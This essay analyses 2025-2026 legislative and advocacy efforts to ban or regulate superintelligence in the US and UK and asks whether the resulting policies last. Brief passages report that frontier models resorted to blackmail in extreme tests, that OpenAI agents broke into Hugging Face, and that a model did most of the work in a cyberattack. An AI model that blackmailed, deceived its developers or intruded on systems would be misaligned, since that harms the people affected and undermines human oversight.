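The bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes the department as a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. Under the rules, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,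 Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

People who tried to get round the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Gizmodo compared the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The reported threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, about half of what outside estimates give for GPT-4. The pause would therefore stop work on new models of roughly GPT-4's scale or larger, including many well short of superintelligence.

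The bill might reach further still, because it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these, which are the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Clark had told the House in 2025 that models from every major laboratory sometimes resorted to blackmail in extreme tests, which is close to deception. Unless the department interpreted "deceive" narrowly, the ban could cover products already on sale. Casar presumably intends a narrow reading, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

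Even some allies had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. No committee appears to have voted on the bill by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

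### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

British parliamentarians held debates specifically about superintelligence, partly because of ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti that campaigns for governments to prohibit it. In November 2024 its staff began briefing legislators on the risk of extinction. ControlAI reports that they have since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

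California Insider reported that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome in 2026, put the number at over 125. Support grew quickly, but the total includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Even if all 125 sat at Westminster, they would be less than a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses.

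Within eight weeks that winter, members held three debates and asked a question in the Lords. None could end in a vote, but a minister had to reply to each. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the first debate on 10 December and divided his speech into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, a website that republishes the official record). He supported the last part by quoting Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the 2023 extinction statement.

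The debate was a small test of the claim that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. Mohamed spent much of his speech on lost jobs, fraud, mental health and energy use. Danny Chambers raised chatbots that give dangerous advice to people with eating disorders. Sarah Russell spent most of her three minutes on AI's bias against women. The subject of extinction may have helped secure the debate, but members used their time to raise whatever worried them.

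On 8 January, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax based a debate on the MI5 chief's warning about autonomous systems and called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). He feared there might be only about five years left to act, according to Westminster Brief.

### The case for and against a moratorium

On 29 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. About half of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

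Hunt's best argument was the precedent set by Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment. In the 1980s, it recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two. Britain settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and its research benefited from clear rules. But the committee was recommending a limit for British laboratories, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Hunt also cited the chemical weapons treaty, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

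The objections were mostly practical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. He preferred an expert commission and a consultation on forcing companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute. The institute, the government body that tests the models, still depends on voluntary agreements for access.

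Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while Britain was restricted. This is unconvincing for al-Qaeda today, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide, though it could become a real problem if training gets much cheaper. Markham's argument was also against a "one-sided moratorium", whereas Hunt had asked for an international one.

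Baroness Lloyd replied for the government without mentioning a moratorium. She said that existing regulators would continue to oversee AI where people use it, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that she could not speculate about legislation. Clement-Jones had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Lloyd also said that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all". That argument makes sense for threats from hostile states, but much less sense for a system that escapes its makers' control.

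Five days later Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, for the government, said there was considerable debate and that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years", though he had not said this (Parallel Parliament). Lord Ranger then said most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if ever, and asked how small AI companies could win government contracts.

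The government's position hardly changed over these months. Lloyd had said in a written answer in November that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and her colleague Kanishka Narayan used the same words in another in December. The campaign had got ministers to discuss superintelligence on the record, but not to promise a law against it.

Committees looked at the subject too. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records evidence given on 17 December by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, and by Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI.

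### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel first tried to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that a minister could order the shutdown of British data centres in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported the amendment, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests it could become the first legal text to define superintelligence. By the time of his PoliticsHome article, Sobel was hoping the Lords would take up the idea.

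On 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work leading to it, create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities.

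Under the quoted wording, a court would have to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities, which is hard to test safely. It would not have to decide what the best human can do, because the wording does not compare the machine with human intelligence. The wording might therefore ban a narrow system that could disable the police and the power grid but allow a brilliant one with no means of harming the state.

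Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. This turned an argument about extinction into one about sovereignty, which may appeal to MPs who find talk of extinction far-fetched.

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. A private member's bill, which comes from an MP who is not a minister, rarely becomes law without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel had some success by that standard, but the narrower measures would be a more substantial result if ministers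 produced them.

### How organised advocacy works

Legislators have few staff and many subjects to follow, so a group that offers them useful work for free can have a lot of influence. Such a group usually starts with a briefing. Miotti said in December 2025 that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence, so a ControlAI briefing may have been the first explanation many of them heard.

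Advocates then help with speeches. Hunt and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support, and Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, and urged MPs to read its briefing. Hunt and Foster both cited the chemical weapons treaty and a remark by Demis Hassabis at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else did. Mohamed and Foster both described a Chinese cyberattack in which Anthropic's model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Shared briefings are a likely explanation for the overlap, though the speakers could also have found all of this in the news.

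The most valuable help is a finished bill, because few backbenchers have the legal skill to draft one. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote Sobel's bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, before the bill had a sponsor in Parliament. The group also gives voters an online tool for writing to their MP. It has begun similar work abroad, and its *Campaign Statement* for Canada quotes David Krueger welcoming lawmakers there who have called for an international prohibition.

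American donors have also paid for staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors to AI safety, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A fellow who drafts a senator's questions can have influence without persuading anyone, by choosing which questions to include.

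### Did donors buy the attention?

Critics argue that a few rich people who fear superintelligence paid for the groups, briefings and fellowships that put it on the agenda, so legislators' interest reflects the donors' views more than public concern or the actual danger. Ashley Hinson, a Republican, raised this suspicion at the House hearing of June 2025, pointing out that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. She asked Clark how the company managed possible conflicts of interest. He replied that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", which did not answer the question. Leach, who is mainly worried about the industry's influence, also refers readers to a Politico report on the Future of Life Institute's $665 million in cryptocurrency.

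The critics are right that the number of debates is poor evidence of spontaneous concern. Foster told the Lords that two debates within a month said "a lot about the concern that is growing", but the same campaign had supported both her and Hunt. It is hard to know how many members would have raised superintelligence without the campaign.

Defenders reply that other interests do the same, with more money. In the British debates, for example, Hunt began by congratulating the government on a scheme, backed by $1 million from Meta, under which AI fellows would spend a year building tools for public services. Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence, was therefore also helping to pay for specialists in government. Lord Ranger, who asked about contracts for small companies, declared that he had co-founded an alliance of more than 200 of them. At the House hearing, members heard that the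 US Army had commissioned four people from leading AI teams as lieutenant colonels. Companies also have lobbyists, and their executives testify because committees want to hear from them.

The comparison shows that singling out safety donors would be unfair, but either kind of influence can still do harm. A voter could reasonably want legislators to disclose who pays their fellows and who drafts their bills, whether the money comes from Meta or Moskovitz. The motives also differ, because a company usually gains financially when it gets its way, while most donors who fear extinction do not. Some of those donors, including Moskovitz, have also invested in Anthropic.

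The money seems to have bought access more reliably than agreement. In Hunt's debate, Tarassenko and Lord Patel took the risks seriously but thought a moratorium would not work. Ministers heard the argument repeatedly and declined to act on it. In America, after years of spending by the donors, most members of the House committee still treated superintelligence as a race to win.

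## Which policies changed, and which lasted

By December 2026, the bills in Washington and London to ban superintelligence had apparently got no further than introduction. Governments and companies had adopted many weaker measures since 2023. Some lasted little more than a year, and several that remained were narrower than their sponsors first proposed.

### Four tests of durability

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that the struggle over a reform continues after it becomes law. The reforms that last tend to break up the old arrangements around a policy and give people reasons to support the new ones. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition.

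Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes many ways laws fail to take hold. Their work suggests four things to check about an AI policy: whether it binds anyone, has staff and money, survives a change of government, and creates groups that will defend it.

Whether a law is binding matters because Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without accepting the downsides of real reform. Staff and funding also matter because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a law can still weaken it by cutting them.

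A change of government puts policies at risk, but ends fewer of them than one might expect. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research estimating that a federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or roughly 10% over the decade. The risk rises when a Congress of a different party inherits the programme. AI measures will probably be less durable, because many are presidential orders or company promises, which one person or one board can withdraw.

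The need for defenders is the hardest for AI safety policies to meet. In the 1960s, Congress spread the Model Cities programme, meant for about a dozen distressed cities, over 227 congressional districts without increasing its budget. No district received enough money to make the programme worth fighting for, and it disappeared within a few years. A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe has a similar problem, since its benefits are spread over everyone and nobody can identify the people it saved. Laws with widely spread benefits can still last, as the Clean Air Act has. Patashnik and Zelizer find that they typically last when they create institutions that favour the common interest, or give service providers an income to protect.

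A policy that is popular at first can still be repealed. Congress passed an expansion of Medicare by a large majority in 1988 and repealed it about a year later, after opponents falsely claimed that all elderly people would have to pay its highest premium.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Aimed at | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | No | Its own frontier models | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
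| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Yes | AI in general, with reporting duties for frontier models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | Mainly frontier models | Still stands, but later summits changed subject |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No | Frontier models | Continues as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No | Frontier models | Now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
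| EU rules for general-purpose models | In law August 2024, duties from August 2025 | Yes | General-purpose AI, with extra duties for the largest models | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | Would have been | Frontier models | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | On federal agencies only | State laws on AI in general | In force, but has overridden no state law by itself |
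| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes | Frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | By October 2026 | Yes | Frontier models | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | July 2026 | Would be | Frontier models | Pending; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Frontier models | First deadline is 31 December |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | No | AI in general | Announced |

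None of the binding measures specifically targets superintelligence. The White House accord and the American name for the dialogue with China both contain the term, but in President Trump's usage it can mean any AI.

### Biden's order and the two institutes

President Biden's order used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, which was part of what campaigners feared. Most of the text was about more familiar subjects, such as privacy, discrimination and jobs, and the order did not stop anyone from training a model.

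The order was binding, and many federal agencies had staff working on it, but a new president could revoke it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order the following January, less than 15 months after it was issued. Companies had little reason to defend a duty to report on themselves, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

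The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, also survived the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It probably survived because security officials and companies both wanted people in government who could test models.

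A year later the administration needed such people more. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to the risk of cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That month two members of the House published a draft bill that would write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), which would make them harder for the next president to close.

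Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems. The institute has staff and money, but it cannot compel a company to do anything. Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but when peers asked about legislation in January 2026, the minister would not speculate.

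### From Bletchley to Paris

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to cooperate and to meet again, but accepted no limit on what anyone could build.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was close to a conditional pause, but no government took responsibility for enforcing it.

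France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. The British government had its own objection, which was that the statement contained too little about national security.

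Trump's election explains only part of the change. The French had chosen the summit's name and broader programme before Americans voted, and India called the next meeting the AI Impact Summit. The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Many governments nominated experts to its panel, and its secretariat is in Britain. The report came out in 2025 and 2026, and it informs officials but doesn't oblige them to act.

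### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act put legal duties on AI companies, which the summits had not done. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

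These rules nearly failed before they became law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, argued that developers of the underlying models should regulate themselves. The final Act included binding rules anyway, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The original timetable gave the European Commission the power to impose these fines from August 2026. The Commission's AI Office has more than a hundred staff.

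The 2026 changes mainly affected other parts of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The same amendments added bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent and on child abuse material.

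The EU delayed rules about present harms while largely leaving in place those about catastrophic risk. Companies and governments had asked for more time mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, but critics of the delay could cite it as support for the argument that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. The delay also shows that a binding law with staff to enforce it can be weakened before parts of it take effect.

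### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the clearest case of attention leading to a narrower law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Both houses passed the bill that August. It would have made developers responsible for preventing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

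Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, after their report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a more modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency law based on their principle of "trust, but verify" (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

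| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Largely kept |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Lost |
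| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | Lost |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | Lost |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects employees and contractors | Mainly protects employees who work on catastrophic risks |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
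| **Data centres for hire** | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | Lost |
| **Public computing cluster** | Planned | Kept, if the state funds it |

The fines show how much weaker the new law is. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that barely qualifies as large.

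SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 requires them to explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. SB 53 covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The dangers include a model that gives expert help with weapons, commits serious crimes by itself or escapes its developer's control, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A large developer must publish a framework for handling these risks and follow it, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

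Wiener made some of these concessions late. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. Late amendments also reduced the number of workers who qualify for whistleblower protection, so *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) calls the protections illusory. That is too strong for safety researchers, whom the law covers, but an engineer in another department who discovers the same danger may have to rely on older, more general laws.

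SB 53 dropped the duties in SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or cost a company a great deal of money. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not explain this change, because he had objected that it singled out large models, and SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would rather have a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one.

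SB 53 adds a requirement that large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters for any future superintelligence, since a company could use a dangerous model in its own research long before selling it. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The incident-reporting rules have a large gap. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The only ground that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents physically hurt no one when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

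SB 53 does fairly well on the tests of durability. It is binding, though it covers a small number of companies and mostly requires disclosure. Existing state offices receive the reports and bring the lawsuits, so it does not depend on a new agency that a later governor could leave unfunded. It has survived a year of hostility from the president. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the attorney general may then enforce it more or less strictly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will have consequences elsewhere in America and abroad. One of Ziosi's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead Newsom's expert group, so the report is not wholly detached.

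The law is also gaining defenders. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent AI audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). As CBS News describes them, these laws govern how audits work and who may carry them out, but do not require every frontier developer to have one. They partly restore what SB 53 left out. They also help create a profession paid to check AI, and Patashnik and Zelizer expect service providers of this sort to protect a law whose benefits are widely spread.

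### New York and Illinois

New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act still gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

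Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity gives each law some protection from repeal, because a company that has already written a framework for California can adapt it for Illinois fairly cheaply, and would save little if only one of the states repealed its law. But all three laws also let a developer disclose a serious risk and go ahead anyway, which is the main weakness of California's law.

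The RAISE Act has not yet faced the test of enforcement, because its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

### The attempts at federal pre-emption

The biggest threat to these laws is federal pre-emption. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. State laws had defenders in both parties, including 17 Republican governors who had written to Congress. Many of the senators and governors who opposed the moratorium wanted to protect laws on child safety, fraud or the imitation of musicians' voices, so the vote was not a vote for limits on superintelligence.

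Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, voted to seek comments on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts any state law that conflicts with it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Butler has a strong case on the president, because an order to federal officials does not bind states. Whether an agency can pre-empt a state law depends on what Congress has authorised it to do.

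An order can still work by putting pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a transparency bill similar to SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). He plans to bring the bill back. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May with a weaker law based on notifying people.

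Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing such a pre-emption. Fiefia, who signed it, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

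In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The loss would be smaller than under a moratorium, because the bill would create federal duties in those areas. But if a later Congress weakened the federal duties, the states could not simply restore their own.

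The industry argues that 50 sets of rules are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, adds that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That concern is fair for laws on age verification or chatbots, but it has little bearing on SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

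In the midterm elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and will control 30 governorships. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that she would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Doing so could deprive the bill of the bipartisan support that protects a law when power changes hands, and Trump could still veto it.

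A floor would also produce new disputes. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, for example. If a state had stricter deadlines than the federal law but weaker protection for whistleblowers, somebody would have to decide which law was more protective overall. In early December AP reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether to pre-empt state laws at all. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the states had been so active. If she is right, the state laws are creating pressure for a national law that might pre-empt them.

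### Promises without a law behind them

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a pledge that applies only to a clear leader is least likely to take effect when competition is most intense.

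SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them rewrite one if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Even so, the pledge lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's binding order.

The White House accord of September 2026 is one page long. Six companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Vance presented the accord as evidence that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

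Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. The accord may have some indirect legal force, because a company that publicly promises audits and does not carry them out could face a deceptive-practice claim. The FTC was already investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. But the FTC's chairman is also a vice-chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, so a case would probably depend on whether the White House wanted one.

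The accord became more concrete on 3 December, when officials and companies set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" for their board committees to meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An observer can at least check whether each company has hired an auditor.

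It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangements for outside assessment a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. The audits might last, partly because firms like hers will want the accord to keep requiring them after the politicians who announced it have moved on.

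The United States announced its dialogue with China on 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. The dialogue does not require either government to limit anything. Axios reported at the time that it would include a channel for discussing AI incidents, and the two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

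American and Chinese officials had met earlier, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss the risks of AI, but they do not appear to have held a second round before Biden left office. He and Xi did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel is more likely to last than general talks, because both governments would need it if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis has lasted for decades for a similar reason, though both governments staffed it around the clock.

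## Whether public attention produces lasting policy

Campaigners ended 2026 with no federal law and several state laws weaker than they wanted. Many still expected more because public interest in AI was growing. Nat Purser told AP that this interest was one reason she was optimistic about the next Congress. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development. He thinks even politicians who oppose any limits know they can't hold that position for long, and that when it breaks "it's going to break dramatically".

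### The campaigners' argument

This optimism rests on three premises:

1. Public attention makes it costly for politicians to do nothing.
2. Politicians respond with measures aimed at the problem that worried people.
3. Those measures survive when attention falls.

Attention produces lasting policy on the right problem only if all three conditions hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, that would happen about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

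The best objection to the first premise is that most voters seem to choose on grounds other than AI, so politicians lose little by ignoring it. The public may also have more influence on some aspects of AI than on others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that members' attention followed the public's when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. Campaigners can reply that politicians also act on losses they fear. Greg Abbott turned against new data centres in Texas before the election, when he could not yet know whether they would lose him votes. But it is hard to name a politician who has lost a seat, or feared losing one, for ignoring superintelligence.

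Critics who doubt that public attention produces lasting policy say that politicians tend to choose the easiest response. They may answer fears that machines will escape control with a voluntary accord or a bill about electricity prices. However, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic risk, and California has since added rules for AI auditors. Even a weak law gives later legislators something to strengthen, though they can also weaken it, as New York did before its law took effect.

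Biden's executive order and Anthropic's promise to pause are the obvious counterexamples to the third premise. Its defenders can answer that neither was a law. This is a good answer, but it means campaigners need politicians to pass laws, which is the hardest response to get from them.

### Downs: attention fades, but institutions remain

Four theories from political science help to test these premises. The economist Anthony Downs proposed the oldest, the issue-attention cycle, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972). The cycle begins with a problem that worries experts but not the public. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost and how many people benefit from leaving things as they are. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and their attention moves to another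 issue. In the last stage, the problem attracts only occasional interest, but the agencies and programmes that the government created in the meantime "almost always persist".

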